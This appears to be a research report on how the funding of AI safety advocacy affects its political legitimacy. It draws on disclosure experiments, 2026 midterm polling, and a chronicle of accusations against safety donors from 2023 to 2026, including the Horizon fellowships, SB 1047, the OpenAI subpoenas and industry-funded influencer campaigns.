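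The disclosure in these experiments was clearer than what most voters see. In a University of California, Davis policy brief, Lesenyie describes randomised experiments on the ways US states make political advertisers identify themselves. In most cases, an ad with the "veiled" disclosure of the McCain-Feingold standard, named after the 2002 campaign-finance law, had the same effect as an ad with no disclosure.

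That helps explain how a super PAC with a name like Jobs and Democracy can comply with the law and still keep most of the benefits of anonymity. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld text disclosures partly because groups seemed to be hiding behind what Lesenyie paraphrases as "dubious sounding names".

Dowling and Wichowsky warned in 2015 that "greater disclosure of ideological interests may not completely offset the group advantage", a more cautious conclusion than Ridout and his colleagues reached. The two teams may have been looking at different kinds of information. People who learn that a group is conservative know something about its goals, but learning that an oil company funds it suggests a motive.

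More explicit notices seem to make people more aware that an ad is trying to persuade them, as Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge would predict. An online experiment with 1,331 people tested notices for targeted political ads based on several proposed or existing laws. Those based on the European Union's Digital Services Act and on the Honest Ads Act, a US proposal, increased this awareness. Isaac and Grayson's studies suggest that whether this awareness hurts the ad depends on whether viewers find the tactic credible.

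### When a citizens' group turns out to be a front

A front group hides its donors, as a committee with a bland name does, but it also pretends that ordinary people are behind the message. Michael Pfau and colleagues tested this kind of deception in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007). Messages from groups whose names hid a corporate sponsor shifted opinion in the sponsor's favour. When participants learned that the group had deliberately misled them, the gains disappeared and the sponsor's reputation suffered.

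In Ridout's experiment, an ordinary political group lost only its extra persuasiveness when people discovered its donors, whereas an exposed front group can leave the company behind it worse off than if it had stayed silent. The difference matters for safety donors because their opponents often use the word "astroturf" for money that is only undisclosed. If voters accept that description, the donors could face the larger penalty even though they never faked grassroots support.

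Front groups can be effective without winning anyone over. In *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), Charles Cho and colleagues had some people use websites like those of real grassroots groups and others use astroturf websites. People who used the astroturf sites became more uncertain about the causes of global warming and humans' role in it.

Creating doubt is probably easier than persuading people that a danger is real. A company that opposes climate rules gains if voters become unsure, and the same may be true of a company that opposes AI rules. Safety donors usually need voters to believe something definite about a technology that is hard to understand. Astroturf campaigns therefore suit them less, and their opponents can use a funding scandal to make people doubt the warnings without refuting any of them.

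These experiments differ from real campaigns in how people learn who is behind a message. Participants in *Poisoning the Well*, for example, learned as a fact that the group was a front, while voters usually hear this as an accusation from a rival, often followed by a denial. Some voters will dismiss the accusation because they distrust the accuser, and others will never hear the denial. An experiment that compared proven astroturfing with a disputed case would be much closer to the position of most safety groups, which have real staff and sincere supporters as well as wealthy funders.

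### What voters know about AI money

Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*, reported on an April 2026 POLITICO poll about money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries. The polling company, Public First, is a British firm that appears to share only its name with the safety network. Its other work for POLITICO includes the survey of UK adults in Walkden (2026), *New Polling for POLITICO*.

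Only 9% of Americans said they had heard of Leading the Future, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Just 3% had heard of Fairshake, even though it had spent more than $40 million against a single senator in 2024, while 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association and 36% of Planned Parenthood Action Fund. When the pollsters asked who was spending the most on the midterms, the most common answer, at 29%, was incorrectly the oil and gas industry.

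The 9% is close to the model's assumption that one in ten people learn who paid for a campaign in a quiet period (q = 0.1), but it measures something else. People may recognise the name Leading the Future without knowing that Andreessen Horowitz funds it or connecting it with an ad signed by Think Big, so the share of viewers who knew who had paid for a particular ad was probably lower. Even with q at 0.09 and d at 0.3, a campaign keeps 97.3% of its effect (1 − 0.09 × 0.3), so an ad that would have persuaded 1,000 people if nobody knew the funder would persuade 973.

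The article gives no recognition figure for any safety group. Leading the Future had started several months before Public First and had raised more than $75 million, so its opponents were probably not much better known among voters by April. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told POLITICO that many voters don't form a view of political money until they learn its source.

Opponents can draw on some general suspicion once people do find out who is paying. In the same poll, 41% said that special interest groups had too much influence over US politics, 23% said they had the right amount, and 12% said too little. But these answers apply to every organised donor, and a voter who said "too much" may dislike Leading the Future and Public First equally.

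### How voters see candidates who take AI money

The POLITICO poll also asked about hypothetical contests, in which respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. This is the most encouraging polling result for safety donors because it concerns candidates with outside support, and support from backers of stricter rules helps, or at least does less harm than support from backers of looser ones.

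However, respondents learned what each group wanted but not who funded it. A person who favours stricter rules could choose the second candidate for that reason alone. Like other surveys, the poll shows that most people prefer the safety side's policy, but it doesn't show how they would react if they also read that the money came from a Facebook co-founder or the staff of an AI company.

In October 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that supports strong AI rules, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, about 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms. About 72% were concerned about spending by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC),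 a pro-Israel lobby that many Democrats now refuse money from. Roughly three-quarters of all respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received funding from super PACs "backed by AI companies or their executives".

Guardrails Action wanted to show that taking the industry's money is a mistake. But taken literally, the question also covers Amodei's $1 million gift to a committee linked with Public First, because he is the chief executive of an AI company. Common Dreams also counts super PACs tied to OpenAI and Anthropic together in its total for industry spending. A campaign against AI money in general can therefore hurt candidates who want the same rules as the campaigners.

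It's unlikely that three-quarters of voters would actually change their minds. A loyal Democrat can truthfully say that AI money would make her less likely to support a Republican she would never have voted for. Respondents also learned the source of the money from the question, and the POLITICO figures suggest that most of them wouldn't know it in a real race. The comparison with AIPAC is more useful than the totals because the same people answered both questions in the same survey. It suggests that AI money is at least as easy to attack as AIPAC money, which candidates already worry about.

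Neither poll separates attitudes toward safety donors from attitudes toward the AI industry. POLITICO's contest distinguishes groups by their goals without identifying their donors, while the Data for Progress question identifies the donors without giving their goals. A respondent who dislikes AI companies might welcome an executive's spending in support of stricter rules, or might become more suspicious because of it. At a Newsweek discussion after the election, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily traced some of the public's frustration to older distrust of large technology companies, particularly social media platforms. If he is right, much of the sentiment these polls measure predates safety donors' campaign contributions.

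### How much AI mattered in the vote

The effect of funding stories also depends on how much voters care about AI, and the 2026 polls seem to disagree widely about this. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called the issue a crucial or major factor, but accounts differ on what the question covered. Gage described its subject as AI and data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes it as AI data centres, as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. On that second description, the figure measures concern about buildings more than concern about what AI systems might do.

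In 2026, NBC and CBS may well have reported the same interviews, so their agreement is probably not independent confirmation. The company SSRS conducted a single poll for both networks and several other news organisations in 2025, according to CBS News, and NBC also worked with other organisations on the 2026 poll.

People oppose data centres for many reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed having one in their community. Opponents were asked to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Only this distrust overlaps much with the case safety donors make, and some of the people who expressed it may simply dislike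 technology companies.

AI came near the bottom when pollsters asked voters to rank issues instead of asking whether one issue was a factor. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% made it their first choice and 3% their second. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that 1% of voters in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option.

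| Poll | What voters could say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, June 2026 | AI is my first or second issue | 4% |
| NBC News, October 2026, in Reason | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026, in Gage | They were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |
| Cygnal, after the election, in Mills | AI drove my vote | 1% |

These results are compatible because a voter can call inflation, health care, immigration and data centres all major factors but can name only one most important issue. The NBC exit poll asked voters to choose the most important issue from a list of six that did not include AI, according to a summary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%.

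Figures from advocacy groups need the same care. On AI data centres, battleground voters preferred Democrats by 21 points in an exit poll that Hart Research conducted and Climate Power publicised (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Knowing which party voters trust on an issue doesn't tell us how many of them voted because of it.

Voters did have clear opinions about AI when asked. A CBS News exit poll found that most expected it to do more harm than good, and some accounts put the share at two-thirds. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. Many voters worry about AI but give it low priority, which is fairly favourable for a donor who wants stricter rules. They will support the rules if they come up, and few follow AI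 closely enough to keep up with an argument about who funds which think tank.

Safety groups are more vulnerable on political corruption, which voters rank much higher than AI. In Puck's poll, 29% named corruption as their first or second concern, about seven times as many as named AI and second only to the cost of living, at 46%. An opponent who wants to hurt a safety group would do better to talk about secret donors and bought politicians than about whether AI is dangerous, which is the change of subject that Schattschneider's theory recommends. The same tactic works against Leading the Future. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who wants AI regulation, told POLITICO that his party's best approach to the AI and crypto groups was "to make their spending an issue". A candidate with help from Public First who did so would invite the reply that they benefit from such spending too.

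### What a direct test would require

To test the question these polls leave open, a researcher could show participants the same ad for stricter AI rules and change only the description of its funder. Some would see no funder, and others would read that the money came from small donors, an unnamed group, a technology billionaire, or an AI company subject to the rules. A sixth version could name a company that wants looser rules, to check whether people react to the donor's industry or to its goals.

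The sample would have to be large. Suppose about half of participants support the rules, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two versions, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each version then needs about

**n = 3.92/δ²**

participants. If an ad raises support by 10 percentage points when nobody knows the funder, and disclosure removes 30% of that, δ is 0.03 and each version needs about 4,400 people. A survey of 3,000 people split among six versions has 500 in each, and could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points. It would probably miss the effect altogether, and someone would then report that voters don't care who pays.

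Real ads usually persuade far fewer people. With the model's quiet-period figures, an ad persuades 2% of its audience, and that share falls by 0.6 points when everyone learns who funded it. Detecting that drop with a direct comparison would require about 109,000 people per version. Asking participants for their opinions before and after the ad would reduce that number considerably, because each person's earlier answer helps predict the later one. But it might also make them suspicious of the ad, which is the reaction the researcher is trying to measure.

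What researchers ask participants afterwards matters as much as whom they sample. Most sponsorship experiments measure opinions of candidates, which suits election ads. To study the legitimacy of AI safety, it would be more useful to ask participants whether they would believe an unpaid professor who supported the rules in the ad, and to ask them again a month later. If the professor lost credibility only when the funder was an AI company, the harm to allies would come mainly from donors like Anthropic's staff, and a foundation with no AI business could spend with less risk to those allies.

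## Accusations against safety donors, October 2023 to June 2026

Rivals and reporters were making accusations against AI safety donors well before the first AI super PAC existed. Between October 2023 and June 2026, opponents accused the donors of planting staff in Congress, writing a California bill that would enrich one of its backers, and manufacturing the American public's distrust of AI.

A record of these attacks shows that opponents can find facts to support the charge and people willing to repeat it, but not that the charge changed anything. A year with many attacks may even be one in which safety donors had unusual influence, because opponents have more reason to attack a group that is succeeding. Evidence that the attacks hurt safety donors would include an official mentioning the funding when cancelling a meeting, or a bill losing votes after a story about its backers.

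### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in temporary policy jobs. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

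These facts suggested billionaire capture, because Moskovitz and Tuna's money was reaching the offices that would write the rules. Critics also told Politico they feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from immediate rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms". These critics suspected the donors in 2023 of protecting AI companies from regulation out of self-interest. Two years later, David Sacks made a contradictory charge of self-interest, accusing Anthropic of using regulation to get ahead of other companies.

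Outlets on the left and right both took up the story. TYT (2023), the left-wing online show also known as The Young Turks, described a "billionaire-backed network" on the day the report came out. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed". *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the right-wing magazine The New American, claimed that wealthy companies were spreading fear of AI to win policies that would help their profits. Open Philanthropy has few natural defenders because the left associates it with Silicon Valley and the right sees it as left-wing.

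The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the story in 2025. It quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who objected that the AI industry was inserting its own people into Congress, where they might write the laws on AI. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or the administration. Lazzaro described the influence as covert, but the Daily Caller's article reproduces Horizon's own announcement that its 2023 fellows were starting work.

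Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and lets their host offices direct their work. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

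Horizon also said that its donors span the ideological spectrum, which is harder to check. Open Philanthropy gave the institute its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave $11.8 million in 2023. For 2024, the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, whose account holders recommend grants without being named in the filings. The stated purpose of the larger grant is "health", although Horizon runs a technology policy fellowship. The early funding was clearly concentrated, but these filings don't show whether it still was in 2024.

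Influence on officials is even harder to show. The Washington Examiner cites Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, who took a Horizon fellow into his office and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give US customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on selling such chips to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks may have wanted the bill regardless of who worked for him. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Comparing offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and did not would give better evidence of influence than any single bill.

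The Banks example also bears on self-interest, because his bill would make it easier for American AI developers, including Anthropic, to buy chips. How much the fellowship's funders would gain depends on which shares they own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that American companies are not currently short of advanced chips. If so, the bill would be worth little to any of the funders.

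### RAND, the lobbyists and a senator's letter

Politico's December 2023 follow-up concerned RAND, a large research organisation that often works for the US government and had received money from Open Philanthropy. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND played a critical role in drafting President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. RAND's spokesman said its job was to research important topics and share the results. But Jason Matheny, its chief executive, had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". This is much better evidence of influence than a fellow's presence in a senator's office, although the White House may have asked RAND to draft what the White House already wanted.

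In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny, citing Politico's articles in his footnotes (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the previous year, and argued that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and of everyone there whom another organisation had paid since January 2021. Much of the letter is about alleged censorship on social media, and the donors are a supporting detail.

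Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Less than a year earlier, a report had described only close ties between the foundation and AI companies.

The letter was a real consequence, since RAND had to decide how to answer a senator, though Cruz was in the minority and could not compel a reply by himself. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but he hardly needed the drafters' funding as a reason. A RAND paper that Cruz quotes had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order.

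Politico covered the subject again in February 2024, when the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had just registered their first lobbyists. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Bordelon's article, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that critics called the lobbying "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition". Technoskeptic's newsletter post *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* objected that groups worried about advanced AI were outspent by at least 200 to one.

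That ratio depends on who is counted. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. That is roughly 85 times what the two nonprofits spent, but it covers every subject the companies lobby on. Lobbying totals also leave out most safety money. Good Ventures' 2023 gift to Horizon was nearly 60 times the two nonprofits' combined lobbying spending for that quarter. The companies far outspent the groups on lobbyists, but the groups relied more on think tanks and fellowships than on lobbying.

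Congress became less interested in strict AI rules in 2024. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once called himself "freaked out" by frontier models, now said he needed to know what threat a law was meant to stop. In the quoted remarks, he questions the evidence for the danger but does not mention who had paid for the warnings.

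Horizon's fellowship programme survived the exposure. Seven weeks after the first report, the Chronicle of Philanthropy published *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's founder that presented the programme as a source of "tech-savvy public servants". Rutgers has since advertised the fellowship to students who can start full-time work by August 2027. Some offices may have quietly turned fellows away after October 2023. Horizon could settle this by publishing how many offices asked for a fellow each year.

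### The sponsors of California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to take steps to prevent their systems from causing a catastrophe. In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill and help a legislator write it. Senator Scott Wiener's bill had three co-sponsors: CAIS, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a shared computing centre for researchers.

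Opponents focused on CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks. In July, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose safety compliance tools seemed suited to producing the audit data the bill would require. Gray Swan had publicly launched three days earlier. CAIS had also received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Pirate Wires accused CAIS of having drafted the bill "in all but name".

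The Gray Swan accusation is the most specific charge of self-interest in the record, because it involves a named person, a named company and a rule that might bring the company customers. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, estimates that the shares were worth about $20 million. Someone who backed the bill mainly to get rich would have kept them and put up with the criticism. His decision doesn't show that the original arrangement was wise, and Gray Swan itself might still have gained from the law.

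The capture charge is weaker than it first appears. Both sides agree that CAIS helped write the bill and that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS. But according to Pirate Wires, Wiener approached CAIS, which then set up its lobbying arm partly because he and other policymakers had contacted it. He had already been attending discussions about AI in San Francisco. He had therefore probably chosen the subject before seeking expert help, though the experts may still have shaped the details.

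Opponents also made the charge in general terms. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, mocked effective altruism in reply to a list of the bill's supporters that included groups Jaan Tallinn had funded (Fortune 2024). A writer at the newsletter From the New World quoted the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who objected that the bill had little evidence behind it and would harm open-source developers. Her quoted objections were not about donors, but the writer claimed to be stating outright what she had only implied, and blamed "unscientific Doomer billionaires" for paying the salaries of a co-sponsor.

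Companies with lawyers and lobbyists seem to have relied less on accusations against the donors. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent long letters to lawmakers, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that opponents stressed the bill's testing requirements and other safety provisions. The donors may have come up more in private meetings. A tweet about billionaires can reach many people who would never read an argument about model testing, but legislators need to be able to explain their votes to constituents.

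Some opponents accused the big AI companies of planning the whole bill as regulatory capture. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, which is strong evidence against that version of the accusation. Astral Codex Ten goes too far in saying their opposition proved the critics "exactly wrong", because a bill that most large companies dislike can still suit one of them. Anthropic came to support the bill after legislators adopted some of its suggestions, and Elon Musk's company xAI also supported it.

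On astroturfing, the clearest distortion of public opinion came from the bill's opponents, who published a poll with slanted wording. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a neutral version, which found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Encode Justice did recruit more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed it, complained that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If he was right, their letters misled legislators about the actors' motives. But the actors were real people who wanted AI companies restrained, so this was ordinary coalition-building.

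The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, despite the stories about funding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Astral Codex Ten rejects that explanation and suggests that Ron Conway, an investor and donor who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote, influenced him. Neither explanation involves the sponsors' funders, so the veto can't count as a legitimacy cost without evidence about what Newsom heard in private.

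The fight may even have improved the donors' standing on the left. The socialist magazine Jacobin covered the bill sympathetically, as a conflict between trillion-dollar companies and civil society groups. Astral Codex Ten suggests that socialists had thought AI safety advocates were stooges of the technology companies until they saw the advocates publicly oppose those companies. A year later California passed SB 53, a narrower law that requires more transparency from leading AI developers.

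### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Axios' *New AI battle* reported that the two sides were already fighting over state laws. The White House had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the ban failed, the company endorsed a major California AI bill.

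Sacks was reacting to an essay and to Anthropic's position on legislation. The company made its first gift to Public First Action several months later, so its political donations can't have provoked the attack.

Critics accused Anthropic of self-interest, and it plainly had a financial interest in how governments regulated AI. Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that it was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, a transparency law that could help the company if complying cost it less than it cost its rivals. Amodei also wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. These positions are as consistent with a sincere belief that AI is dangerous as with seeking a commercial advantage.

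Anthropic's behaviour towards the administration fits the charge less well. Companies that want to shape their own regulation usually avoid insulting the people who will write it, but Amodei had backed Kamala Harris for president and likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Axios judged that the company's regulatory efforts might help it recruit researchers but would not help it in Trump's Washington. It also asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from Silicon Valley money themselves.

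Amodei replied with a long statement about "inaccurate claims", in which he stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about maximising AI's benefits and limiting its harms. Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in the company. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the attack from Anthropic to an "AI safety industrial complex", which he accused of using California to sneak in national rules.

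In November Sacks went further and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on research by the technology and culture researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had mapped hundreds of organisations that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. She put their combined spending at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source.

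The total is believable, since Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million. But Weiss-Blatt's sum covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it, and a grant for technical research is not propaganda. Her map also includes university laboratories and blogs that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. A shared funder shows that the money is concentrated, but proving that the funder told recipients what to think would take grant conditions, correspondence or a pattern of groups losing money after they disagreed.

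Weiss-Blatt concluded that the network was "a top down one" rather than a grassroots movement. Sacks went further, claiming that donors had created public distrust of AI. His evidence was that 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government priority, so this gap can't isolate the effect of a few foundations. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that distrust grew where and when the money arrived.

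Americans' fears about AI also count against him. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the wealthy donors talk about extinction. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a column from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI that criticizes the safety movement, describes a large study in which a British group tested alarming messages about AI. The message that AI would cause human extinction largely failed, so if donors did spend $1 billion promoting it, they had little success.

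The same column objects that organisations are searching for whatever messages will turn people against AI. Many political campaigns work this way, and someone who dislikes manipulation might object to all of them. The practice would become astroturfing if a campaign then paid people to present the most effective message as their own opinion.

Roytburg also quotes Open Philanthropy's reply that leaders of both parties recognise the risks of AI and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. Neither side produced evidence that settles what the donors had asked of their grantees. Access to government did not obviously suffer. When Bloomberg reported that Sacks's criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, Sacks denied it and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

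### OpenAI's subpoenas

While Sacks was publicly criticising the safety groups' funding, OpenAI was investigating it through a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against the company. OpenAI suspected that its nonprofit critics were working with Musk or other competitors. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, which they called overly broad, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In early August, OpenAI subpoenaed both the organisation Encode and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, personally, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025). Calvin had worked for CAIS during the SB 1047 fight.

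OpenAI wanted documents about Musk and Meta, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Sues Nonprofits*. It also demanded a wide range of communications, including those with journalists and lawmakers, from the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a way to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest. He argued that Encode had made itself part of the case by siding with Musk. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

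This charge also alleged self-interest, with the rival companies supposedly hiding behind the nonprofits. Documents could prove it, but Calvin is reported to have had none of those OpenAI asked for about Musk and Meta. He complained that OpenAI struggled to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, denied ever speaking to Musk or taking his money, and had publicly criticised Musk's running of xAI. None of these accounts describes a payment from Musk or Meta to either group.

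The subpoenas were also more closely connected to OpenAI's own affairs than to safety donors. Several of the groups had opposed its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure, and one of them, the San Francisco Foundation, is a community foundation with interests far beyond AI. OpenAI was looking for evidence that competitors had funded the groups, and it did not ask about Moskovitz or Tallinn, whose giving Weiss-Blatt was documenting in detail.

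Even so, the subpoenas did the most concrete damage of any episode. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the case, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could silence it as effectively as intimidation. This is his own account, and the insurers may have feared large legal bills regardless of who funded the group, so the refusal may not be a legitimacy cost in the strict sense. The accusation still hurt a nonprofit that was 19 months old and had far less money to defend itself than any large donor.

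The effect spread beyond the groups that received subpoenas. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about OpenAI in 2026. A small organisation considering a campaign on AI might reasonably have stayed out.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms for military use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. In a statement reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War*, he accused Anthropic of trying to force the military into submission while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, barring military contractors from doing business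 with it, and giving it six months to hand over its work.

A cabinet secretary used the name of the donors' movement as an insult while cutting off Anthropic, which funds AI safety politics. This may appear to be the greatest damage to the donors' legitimacy. Anthropic had recently given its first $20 million to Public First Action, but the timing alone doesn't show that the donation and the cutoff were connected.

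But Hegseth's complaint was about the contract. He objected that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and he mentioned no super PAC, candidate or donation. Forum members who discussed his statement took the disagreement to be about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One pointed out that Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle but considered the technology too unreliable for now. A company that refused the same uses but spent nothing on politics would have had the same dispute.

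The reference to effective altruism may still have mattered. It gave Hegseth an easy way to present a commercial refusal as ideology, and a bad reputation could have made compromise harder for both sides. One forum member argued that the movement had a serious image problem with half of American politics and that others in the discussion were making it worse. Measuring this effect would require a similar contractor that insisted on the same restrictions but had no association with effective altruism. Until there is such a case, the sanctions are evidence of the consequences of refusing the Pentagon but provide almost no evidence about the effects of political giving.

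### Paid voices on the industry's side

The best-documented astroturfing of the period came from opponents of strict rules. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, supplied sample scripts. The agency chose creators with left-of-centre followers, and the campaign did not disclose who was paying. Viewers would have taken the videos for personal opinions, so the campaign fits the definition of astroturfing.

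The article also describes a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner. Detection software classified 69% of them as entirely machine-written, though such software makes mistakes. Johnston of the Midas Project traced the site to political consultants connected with Leading the Future's network. He had a grievance against OpenAI, whose president helps fund that network, so his findings should be checked independently. The newsletter also gets the timing wrong when it says Calvin received a fake interview request months before his subpoena. OpenAI served that subpoena in August 2025, four months before the site began publishing.

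Even with those reservations, the influencer story includes an agency, a price and a script. Roytburg's account of the case against safety donors contains nothing so specific. Opponents could point to concentrated wealth, overlapping jobs and, by the spring of 2026, Public First Action's anonymous donors, but they had not exposed any paid show of public support.

None of this seems to have protected the politicians who agreed with the donors. *The Influence Machine* cites policy contacts in Washington who believed that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid positions in favour of AI safety because Leading the Future had promised to make an example of Alex Bores. Members who follow that advice fear what the industry might spend in their next primary, and would fear it just as much if nobody had heard of Dustin Moskovitz.

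## What happened to candidates backed by safety money

Bores lost on 23 June 2026, giving Leading the Future the example it had promised. Other politicians might conclude from his defeat that the AI industry can beat a candidate who crosses it, or that help from the safety side is itself a burden. Only the second conclusion would count as a legitimacy cost. A House primary in Oregon had raised the same doubt four years earlier, when a candidate from the effective altruism movement lost with about $10 million in support.

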